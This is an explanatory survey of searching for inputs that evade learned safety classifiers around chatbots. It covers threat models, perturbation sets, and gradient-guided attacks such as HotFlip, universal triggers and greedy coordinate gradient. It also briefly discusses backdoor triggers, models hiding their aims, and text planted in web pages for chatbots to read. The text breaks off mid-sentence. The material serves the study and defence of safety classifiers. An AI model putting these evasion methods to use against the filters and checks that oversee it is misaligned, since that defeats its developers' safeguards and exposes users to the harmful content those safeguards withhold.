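# Worst-Case Input Search Against Learned Safety Classifiers

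## What is a safety classifier, and what is its worst case?

A safety classifier is a trained model that gives a text or action a score for being unsafe and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots put such classifiers around their language models, for instance to stop requests for help with weapons. Spam filters work similarly but are older and simpler. Developers train a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe, then usually test it on similar examples. A good test result means the classifier is right about most texts that resemble the test data, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle a text written to evade it.

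Worst-case input search means deliberately looking for such texts. A text it finds is usually called an adversarial example, meaning an input chosen so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

### From a text to a score

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. Many layers of arithmetic then turn these lists into new ones, called activations, and the last step of a classifier computes a single number from them, the score.

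Suppose a toy classifier's final list for some text has just two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5. The classifier multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results and subtracts 0.5, which gives 2.0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the text. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each number, about 0.21 for the first and −0.105 for the second. Lowering the first number by 0.1 therefore lowers the score by about 0.02, and anyone who knows the gradient can tell which way to change each number to lower the score. In a real classifier, the same calculation runs back through all the layers to the token embeddings.

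A classifier can err in two ways. A false negative is an unsafe input that it does not flag; a false positive is a safe input that it does. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give real counts for a spam filter, which they tried on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 481 spam messages | 387 | 94 (false negatives) |
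| 2,412 legitimate messages | 2 (false positives) | 2,410 |

The filter's recall, meaning the share of unsafe inputs that it flags, is 387 out of 481, or 80.5%. It blocks fewer than one legitimate message in a thousand. The balance between missed spam and blocked legitimate messages depends on the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues derived from points assigned to each outcome. A correct answer earned 1 point, a missed spam message lost 1 and a blocked legitimate message lost 10. Under this scoring, flagging a message gives the higher expected score only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. They then raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message to 1,000 points, which raises the required odds to about 500 to 1. The filter then blocked one legitimate message instead of two, and missed 165 spam messages instead of 94.

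### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's request before the language model starts to answer. An output classifier scores the answer, and if it sees only the answer, it can misjudge text whose meaning depends on the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that Anthropic built for this reason. It scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request, one batch of tokens at a time as the model produces them. In all these positions, the classifier is often itself a language model, usually a smaller one, and is called a guard model.

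An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. The linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues has the same form as the toy classifier above. At each token, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and applies a sigmoid. The monitored model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Developers can also chain classifiers, so that one that uses little compute scores everything and one that uses more scores only what the first has flagged. In one of the Anthropic designs, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low.

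The classifier's position also affects how directly an adversary controls what it scores. The adversary writes the text that an input classifier scores, but can influence the score of an output classifier or a probe only through the language model, by finding a request whose answer or activations will score low.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Both rates measure how often the system interferes with ordinary use, but not how low an unsafe request can score.

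### Average case and worst case

Write f(x) for the score of an input x and t for the threshold. The average-case error on unsafe inputs is an expectation over ordinary data: draw an unsafe x from the stream of inputs that usually arrive, count 1 if f(x) ≤ t and 0 otherwise, and take the mean over many draws. This is simply 100% minus the recall. The worst case is a different sort of quantity:

min f(x), over all unsafe inputs x that the adversary may choose.

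If this minimum is above t, the classifier flags every unsafe input in the set. Otherwise, at least one gets through, and someone who can find it has little need for others.

Suppose a classifier has 99.9% recall, every unsafe request has 10,000 wordings that keep its meaning, and the classifier flags 9,990 of them for each request. A person who picks one wording at random fails 999 times in 1,000. But someone who can try wordings one after another and see each result will succeed on every request, after about 900 tries on average, or 15 minutes at one try a second. The wording that worked will work again, because the same text gets the same score. If recall rises to 99.99%, one wording per request still gets through, and a blind search finds it in about 5,000 tries on average. The higher recall delays the person by about an hour but doesn't prevent them from succeeding. A search guided by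 a gradient, say, or by a sense of what the classifier misses needs far fewer tries.

The spam filter shows the same thing with real messages. Dalvi and colleagues let an adversary who knew the filter completely add up to 20 words to each spam message and change nothing else. The number of spam messages the filter missed rose from 94 to 481, which was all of them. False positives stayed at 2, so a check on legitimate mail would not have revealed the problem. This filter was crude by present standards, but a far better classifier can also do well on average and still have failures that people can find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, report one that missed only 2 of 2,447 unsafe texts on ordinary data, at a threshold so strict that it also flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. At the looser threshold used for collecting attacks,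 hired writers kept finding unsafe texts that it missed.

Even without an adversary, a clean record in average-case testing gives assurance only about a number of later uses that is small compared with the number of tests. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that grew out of research at OpenAI, assumes that test inputs and later inputs are independent draws from the same source. If every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start and n inputs produce no failures, the chance of at least one failure in the next m inputs is m/(n + m + 1). After 100,000 clean tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 1,000 uses and about 91% over the next million.

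An adversary breaks the assumption behind this calculation. Some learning methods adapt to data that change for reasons unrelated to an adversary, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. An adversary creates this dependence by choosing inputs because the classifier gets them wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example that shows how much the two measures can differ. In it, a catastrophe occurs only if an input has 20 features together, each of which appears in one input out of 100. If the features occur independently, the failure rate is 10^−40, so no feasible test set would contain a failure. But a person who could produce each feature by choosing certain words would have to make only 20 choices.

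### Who does the searching

The most obvious person to look for a classifier's worst-case inputs is a misuser, who wants the content it is meant to withhold and needs to succeed only once. The Alignment Research Center warns that misusers may put more resources into this search than the developer did. It also mentions that users who aren't attacking the classifier may accidentally come across inputs nobody had tried.

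Sometimes the attacker is a third party, rather than the user or the developer, who plants text on a web page or in an e-mail and waits for someone to ask a language model to summarise it. The user is harmless and may well be the victim. A classifier that scores only what the user typed will never receive the planted text. The practice is older than language models. Dalvi and colleagues mention webmasters who doctored pages and links to climb the search rankings, and search engines that rewrote their ranking formulas in response.

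The developer may also search for failures, either directly or through a red team, a group that attacks a system on the developer's behalf to find its faults. A red team can have access to the weights and gradients, and it won't be banned for sending suspicious requests. But its task is much harder than the misuser's, because it has to find the failures that others would find or give good grounds for believing there are none. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs, and asking how likely it is to produce a catastrophic one. A team that has found nothing in a month may still have had a small chance of finding a failure each day, and later users will have many more days in which to trigger one.

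### From spam filters to worst-case guarantees

Dalvi and colleagues described the contest between spammers and filters as a game with penalties on both sides. Spammers at the time were already padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In the game, the adversary gains when a spam message gets through but incurs a penalty for each change, so it looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the message's score under the threshold. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. The best way to add words against such a filter is to start with the lowest-scoring ones and continue until the total is under the threshold.

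They also designed a filter to counter this adversary. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that the adversary produced the message by disguising another spam message, and counts that probability as evidence of spam. Misses under the word-adding attack fell from 481 to 93, with no false positives. This result covers only one move by each side, with the adversary still targeting the old filter. When the researchers simulated further rounds, the game never reached a stable state. The filter learned to treat the words spammers had added as signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and soon the filter treated them as innocent again. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) removed another assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer it.

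Research on fooling classifiers grew much larger when it reached neural networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers mislabel pictures through changes too small for people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In a widely reproduced example from later work, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after an almost invisible change, "gibbon" with 99.3%. Spam filters built on word counts were already known to be easy to fool, but these pictures showed that a network could be accurate on ordinary photographs and still give absurd answers on nearly identical ones.

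In his essay "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks more generally for models that never fail catastrophically on any input, a weaker requirement than never making mistakes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts his notion of "acceptable" behaviour, which has two conditions: a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average is good enough, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable.

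The same essay gives an example from Christiano in which search is bound to fail. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model that misbehaved only when it saw those two primes would pass every test anyone can now build, because the tester would first have to factor the number. Once somebody published the factors, any user could trigger the misbehaviour. The example concerns a model that is hiding its aims, which is a stranger case than a classifier with blind spots. But it shows that, in testing generally, some failing inputs are practically impossible to find even though they are easy to recognise.

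When a safety classifier misses an unsafe text, the miss can do catastrophic damage even if it is an ordinary mistake, so a definition of catastrophe can't exclude ordinary mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues counted every unsafe text that their classifier passed as a catastrophic failure.

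## Which inputs is the adversary allowed to choose?

A classifier's worst case depends on which inputs the adversary may choose. A classifier that flags a request however badly it is misspelled may still miss a paraphrase. Testers therefore define the adversary in advance, in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count computational effort among the capabilities. A threat model should therefore specify the adversary's goal, knowledge, allowed inputs and computational budget.

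The adversary's goal is the mistake it wants the classifier to make. For a safety classifier, this is usually a false negative. An adversary who wants a rival's harmless web page blocked would look for false positives instead. Testing for one kind of mistake gives little information about the other.

A white-box adversary has the classifier's weights and gradients, while a black-box adversary sees only its outputs, which may be scores or just whether it flagged the text. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a password, if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single random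 number added to every score does not, because anyone who can predict the true score can subtract it from the reported score to find the number.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also ask, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, whether the adversary or the defender moves first. If the adversary must choose a method before the defender trains the classifier, the defender can train on samples of that method's output. Usually, though, the defender trains the classifier first and the adversary adapts to it.

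The budget limits the queries, computing time or money the adversary can use. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 10 of a request's 10,000 wordings. If the provider closes a person's account after ten tries, that person succeeds only about one time in 100.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. A threat model gives the claim definite limits. If a developer claims that no change of up to three words will fool a classifier, an attack that changes four words does not refute the claim, although it may show that the claim has little practical use.

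### Why the set used for pictures does not carry over

Most research on pictures uses a small-norm ball. A greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The commonest version of the ball around a picture x is

{x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i},

which means that the adversary may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Other versions limit the total change or the number of changed pixels. Researchers choose ε so small that no change within the ball should alter what the picture shows. The label of the original then applies to everything in the ball, and a program can test any number of altered pictures without a person looking at them.

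Even for pictures, the norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which nobody had yet broken within that limit. Their attack changed the background by any amount but left each digit and the pixels around it untouched, and it fooled the classifier every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, with a median of six queries before the first error.

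Text has no small changes of this kind. Tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so token 501 is no nearer to token 500 than to any other. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Removing "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" turns a safety warning into a dangerous instruction, so a classifier should label the two sentences differently. But a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a request without changing what is requested. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct label has changed.

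### Perturbation sets for text

Researchers have put several other sets in place of the ball. The simplest is word substitution. The tester gives each word w a list L(w) of permitted replacements, usually synonyms, and the perturbation set of a text w₁w₂…wₙ is

{v₁v₂…vₙ : each vᵢ is wᵢ or a member of L(wᵢ)}.

If the adversary can only replace "buy" with "purchase" or "get", and "cheap" with "inexpensive", the set of allowed inputs for "buy a cheap watch" has 3 × 2 = 6 texts, including the original. A person can read the lists of replacements beforehand and remove bad synonyms. But the number of words and their order are fixed, so the set leaves out most of the ways people rephrase things.

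Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, use edit distance instead. Their set contains every text that the adversary can reach with at most r insertions, deletions and substitutions:

{x′ : dist(x, x′) ≤ r}.

Going from "buy cheap watches now" to "buy really cheap watches" takes one insertion and one deletion, so the distance is 2. The threat model must also specify whether an edit changes a word or a character, and it may forbid some kinds of edit. Huang and colleagues use word edits. In one of their examples, an attack program got a spam message past an ordinary classifier by inserting two words. No word-substitution set contains the altered message, however long its lists, so a certificate for substitutions alone would not cover it.

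With an added suffix, the adversary leaves the original text as it is and appends any k tokens:

{xs : s is any sequence of k tokens}.

For "buy a cheap watch", the set includes that sentence followed by a line of poetry, but far more of its members are that sentence followed by gibberish. It is effectively an edit-distance set that permits only insertions at the end. The spammer in the earlier example, who could add up to 20 words to each message, had much the same freedom. The label usually still applies because the unsafe request remains in full, but a suffix can cancel the request.

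These sets grow quickly. The table gives their sizes for a text of 20 words, with 5 substitutes for each word and, in the last three rows, a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Perturbation set | Number of texts |
| --- | --- |
| At most 2 words replaced from the lists | 4,851 |
| Any of the words replaced from the lists | 6²⁰, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| At most 1 edit | about 2 million |
| At most 2 edits | about 2 × 10¹² |
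| A free suffix of 20 tokens | 50,000²⁰, about 10⁹⁴ |

At a million texts a second, a generous speed for a classifier built from a language model, a computer would finish the first set at once and the set with two edits in about 24 days. The full substitution set would take 116 years, and no computer could finish the suffix set. A tester can therefore search exhaustively for the exact worst case only in the smallest sets. For the others, Schwinn and colleagues describe two ways to bound the worst case. An attack finds one bad input, which shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a certificate proves that it is no worse than some limit.

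One further set brings the ball back. A token cannot change by a small amount, but the numbers in its embedding can. If e₁,…,eₙ are the embeddings of the text, a ball in embedding space is

{(e₁ + δ₁,…,eₙ + δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i}.

Suppose a toy classifier gives a word the embedding (0.80, 0.30). The ball of radius ε = 0.1 around it includes (0.75, 0.36), which is very likely not the embedding of any word. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the original word is the only real text in the ball, and a person typing into a chat window can't submit any of the other points. Attacks that use those points need access to the model's internals, and Schwinn and colleagues regard such attacks as mostly a tool for developers.

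Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, also work inside the classifier, but without a starting text. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers, recorded the activations just before the final score, and drew a box around them, counting everything inside as harmful. Such a box is hard to draw well. In a trial with 100 toxic texts held back, the box for the largest classifier, built on Llama-3.1-8B, contained only 23% of them. When a point in the box gets a low score, nobody can turn it back into a text to check whether it is a real failure.

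The least restrictive rule allows any input whose correct label is beyond doubt. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest under this rule. Defenders would submit programs that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" to a picture. Attackers would get the complete code and the trained model and could submit any picture, including a doctored photograph, a rotated one or one they had come across. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird and the program said "bicycle", or the other way round. To stop programs from abstaining all the time, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The large prize would go to a program that survived for 90 days without a single confident mistake. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later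 contest, on a much larger collection of pictures, that also let attackers make large and visible changes.

Ziegler and colleagues gave their hired writers the same freedom with text. The classifier judged whether the next sentence of a story described an injury to a character. The writers could submit any story opening and any continuation in which a character was injured.

### Who decides that a changed text is still unsafe?

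Each of these sets may contain texts that are no longer unsafe. If a search turns a request for a weapon into a request for a recipe, the classifier is right to let it through. Someone therefore has to check that the altered text is still unsafe before counting a failure.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined how well published attacks met the conditions that researchers had placed on altered texts. They sorted these conditions into four kinds: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in spelling, or look untampered with to a reader. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" fails on grammar. An attack need not meet all four, since a paraphrase, for instance, may be far from the original in spelling.

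Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose developers said they preserved meaning and grammar and aroused no suspicion. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier that labels reviews as favourable or unfavourable changes its label. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's than in the originals. People asked to identify which sentences a computer had altered were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

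In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a favourable review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed to unfavourable. This counted as a successful attack, though a reader might well agree with the new label.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reports a separate human study in which people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The disagreement probably comes partly from the questions participants were asked. As Morris and colleagues remark, people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. People can also label a text correctly after its meaning has shifted, since a muddled review can still be recognisably favourable. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020)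 evaluated a wider range of attacks and found that most produced text that was often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues next kept TextFooler's search and tightened its rules. They raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, demanded a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts, and rejected any new grammatical error. People now rated the preservation of meaning at about 4. The attack's success rate collapsed:

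| Test data | Success under the original rules | Success under the stricter rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, whole documents | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The rule about individual words caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. When the researchers removed that rule and kept the others, the rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by only a percentage point or two. Most of the original attack's success therefore depended on replacements that were not really synonyms.

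They also found that differences in the rules had distorted a comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When both attacks followed the same rules on single sentences, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. GeneticAttack's search also needed far more queries, about 3,200 per text against 77, so the ranking might well be reversed with a limit of 100 queries. Readers need to know the perturbation set and the query limit to interpret a success rate.

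The low figures under the stricter rules do not prove that the classifiers were robust. A similarity requirement of 0.98 probably also rejects many good paraphrases. Morris and colleagues tried only word-by-word substitution, so their results do not show how the same classifiers would perform against attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

For a safety classifier, some of the four conditions don't matter and another needs restating. A person who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot has no reason to write grammatically or avoid suspicion, because no human screens the request. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a pirate streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright detector. The viewers can see that something is wrong but don't care. Someone who plants text on a web page for a chatbot to read may have to be more careful, because the page's owner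 or a visitor might notice it. In both cases, the text's exact meaning can change as long as it remains unsafe, as when a request for one poison becomes a request for another.

People usually make that judgement. The rules set by Brown and colleagues required the judges to be unanimous and excluded ambiguous pictures. This makes each reported failure hard to dispute but leaves borderline cases untested. In training, Ziegler and colleagues instead treated every text that a labeller marked "Unsure" as injurious. When they tested the finished classifiers, two people other than the writer checked each attack, and a third decided if they disagreed. Human checks are slow, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues, citing tests published by early 2025, warn that such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A company may also update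 the judging model without notice, which may change the result when the same test is run again.

### A text that must also work on the model behind the filter

A false negative doesn't help a misuser if the language model behind the filter refuses or misunderstands the request. The misuser needs a text x that passes the filter, meaning f(x) ≤ t, and for which the model's answer M(x) contains the help they wanted. If there is an output classifier, M(x) must pass that too. Schwinn and colleagues add that a provider may watch how users behave, such as how many requests they send, which limits the search.

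Suppose again that the filter misses 10 of the 10,000 wordings of a request, and that the model gives a useful answer to one wording in ten. If the two are independent, on average only one of the 10 missed wordings gets a useful answer, and for about 35% of requests none does. In practice they are unlikely to be independent. A wording too obscure for the filter to recognise the request may also be too obscure for the model to answer usefully, but a wording that makes the request look innocent may both get past the filter and make the model less likely to refuse.

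A tester who attacks only the filter will therefore find false negatives that no misuser could exploit. These may not stay harmless, because the second condition depends on the model. When a company replaces the model with one that can interpret more inputs, texts that used to produce nonsense may start to produce answers, even if the filter stays the same.

### Realistic adversaries and measurable sets

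Gilmer and colleagues criticized a setup that they counted in well over fifty recent papers, in which the adversary receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small-norm ball. Many of these papers presented their work as a contribution to security, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for and found no real attacker who would have to follow such rules. A spammer composes the whole message, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of adding the subtle markings that were a favourite example in the literature.

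Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the adversary submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary test data, so every one would eventually fail. Several defences had improved robustness inside the ball but made the classifier worse on ordinary data, which made this attack easier. They want researchers to start from attacks that actually happen, and they praise an earlier spam filter built to handle deliberate misspellings because spammers really were misspelling words.

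Carlini and colleagues agree that robustness inside a small ball does not imply robustness against a realistic adversary. They defend using the ball because a classifier that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against an adversary with more freedom, and because the ball is defined precisely enough for researchers to measure progress and compare results. The first reason rests on the fact that adding inputs to a set cannot raise the lowest score over that set. For the same reason, Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a sign of a faulty test when a defence appears to do better against a stronger adversary than against a weaker one.

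The two groups overlap. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the ball as a toy problem, is an author of both papers and the contest proposal. In a passage of the Gilmer paper marked as his own view, he objects to judging a classifier by how much of the input space it gets wrong, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and whether the same ones work on many models. A very small region of errors can be worse than a large one if everybody knows where to look. He also defends small-norm research as basic science that may help security later. The paper as a whole is less hopeful, and reports that the best solutions to the toy problem had so far not carried over to other kinds of attack.

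The argument of Carlini and colleagues applies to text only if the small set lies inside the set that the real adversary can use, a condition that pictures mostly satisfy. A synonym set doesn't meet it when its members are no longer unsafe, and the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected show how often that happens. A ball in embedding space doesn't meet it either, because most of its points are not texts, so a failure there may not correspond to anything that someone could type. Robustness over the ball is more informative, because a classifier that flags everything in a ball large enough to include the embeddings of all the permitted synonyms also flags every text that those synonyms can produce.

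Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to choose problems in which the label is easy to check. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use particular slurs, which a program can detect, or reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The developers know that the trigger exists, so an attack that finds no working input has missed one that exists. *Position* (2025), a paper on the same difficulties, also finds that attacks on language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problems with images. Schwinn and colleagues concede that narrow tests can create a false sense of security, and that people have found simple rewordings that defeated models after automatic attacks had missed them.

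Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test that lies between the two positions. A developer collects several families of changes that preserve the content, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on a family left out of training. For text, one might train on misspellings and synonyms and test on changes of style. The result would give some idea of how the classifier performs against an adversary whose methods the developer did not foresee, though it would not be a worst case.

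## How can gradients guide a search through text?

Perturbation sets for text are usually too large to search exhaustively, but a white-box adversary can use the gradient to decide which changes to try. Most gradient searches for text adapt a method that researchers first used on images.

### Projected gradient descent

Take a picture x and the ball of allowed pictures around it. Projected gradient descent changes every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction lowers the score f, moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats:

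xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇f(xₜ))).

Here ∇f is the gradient, "sign" keeps only whether each of its numbers is positive or negative, and Π moves the result back into the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the rule with a plus sign because their adversary raises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. They used the procedure to attack classifiers and to make training examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

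The procedure can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the attack worse, even though a much better point exists elsewhere in the ball. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of ten pictures. The runs ended about as far apart as points chosen at random, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that an isolated point with a far higher loss might exist, though none of their runs had found one.

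Nothing in the formula requires pixels, so a tester can also run it on embeddings. Suppose a toy classifier reads one word of a text, with embedding (a, b), while the other words stay fixed. It computes the total

z = 1.5a² − a − b + 0.25

and turns this into a score with the sigmoid function. The vocabulary has only four words, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The current word is at (1, 0) and scores 0.68, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags it.

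Suppose the adversary can change each number by at most 0.35, in steps of 0.1. After four steps and a move back to the 0.35 limit, the search reaches (0.65, 0.35), which scores 0.47. The classifier no longer flags the input, but none of the four words has this embedding, so nobody could type it. The nearest word is the starting word, and rounding to it brings the score back to 0.68. A larger limit would let the search move further, but the word nearest to a low-scoring point may still have a high score.

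### Estimating the effect of each swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, consider only replacements that exist. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the total at e, then the swap should change the total by roughly

g · (e′ − e),

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In the toy classifier, the gradient at (1, 0) is (2, −1). Moving to (−1, 2) changes the embedding by (−2, 2), so the estimate is 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 2 = −6. The table compares the estimates with what happens when the classifier scores each word.

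| Replacement | Estimated change in total | Actual change | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.44 |
| (−1, 2) | −6 | 0 | 0.68 |

The estimates rank the words in exactly the wrong order. The word with the best estimate changes nothing, and the only word that gets under the threshold has the worst estimate. The gradient is the slope at the current word, but a swap moves well away from that word, and in this classifier the total starts to rise again once *a* falls below a third. The word at (−1, 2) is also the furthest from the current word. The estimate grows with distance, so the swaps ranked highest tend to be those for which the formula is least reliable.

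For this reason, a careful search uses the estimates only to make a shortlist. It runs the classifier on each text in the shortlist, keeps the one with the lowest score, computes a new gradient there and repeats. In this example, a search that shortlisted all three words would find the one at (1, 1). In a real classifier with 50,000 tokens, one gradient computation gives estimates for every token at every position, and the search might then need to run the classifier on only 20 texts.

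Ebrahimi and colleagues built their method for classifiers that read text character by character. They use beam search, computing a new gradient after every change, adding up the estimates along each sequence of changes and continuing from the 10 sequences with the best totals. For a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols, 20 rounds take about 200 runs of the classifier and 200 gradient computations. Scoring every possible change exactly at each round would take about 2.8 million runs.

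The search was tested on a classifier that sorts news reports into four topics, and it could alter up to 10% of the characters in a report. For more than nine reports in ten, it made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a report about a South African township from "World" to "Science and Technology". When people sorted the altered reports, their median accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals, so the topics were still mostly recognizable.

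Whole words proved much harder to swap without changing the meaning. The researchers tried the method on film reviews under strict rules. A word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and common words such as "the" had to stay. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one case, the classifier relabelled an unfavourable review as favourable when "good" was changed to "terrific" in a sarcastic remark. The low rate fits what Morris and colleagues later found, that strict rules on synonyms removed most of an attack's success.

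### One addition for every text

A search can also look for a short piece of text, called a trigger, that fools the classifier whatever text it is attached to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, start with a repeated filler word and replace it one position at a time. At each position, they use the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, to shortlist about 20 candidates, then compute each candidate's exact score on the whole batch. This greatly improved their results compared with accepting the candidate the gradient ranked highest. They also tried taking a gradient step and rounding to the nearest token, which took longer to reach good triggers.

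Adding three words cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the researchers had barred words that themselves express approval or disapproval. Adding one word reduced it to 46%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%. In a second task, classifiers judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it did, a single added word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. Each of the five words the researchers report had this effect on all three classifiers tested, including one that they had left out of the search.

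Most of the successful words in the second task were unusually common in training examples of the attack's target class. The classifiers had learned this shortcut from their data, which helps explain why the same word fooled several of them. A safety classifier could learn a similar shortcut if, say, most of its safe examples came from cooking forums.

A defender who learns of a universal trigger can block it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) adds that earlier triggers were ungrammatical and that simple checks could detect them. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports effective triggers that looked natural to people, so a check for gibberish would not catch every trigger.

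Later searches use more computation to score candidate texts exactly. Greedy coordinate gradient, published in 2023, uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token of an added suffix, then scores a large random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and keeps the best text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) groups it with HotFlip as a search that uses gradients to guide token swaps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested it on language-model classifiers of spam and film reviews, alongside an attack that adds random tokens. The random attack is a useful comparison because some classifiers fail on almost any odd suffix, in which case the gradient contributes little to the attack's success.

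### Searching over probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, instead keep the search continuous until its last step. For each position in the text, their program stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. The classifier receives a weighted average of all the token embeddings,

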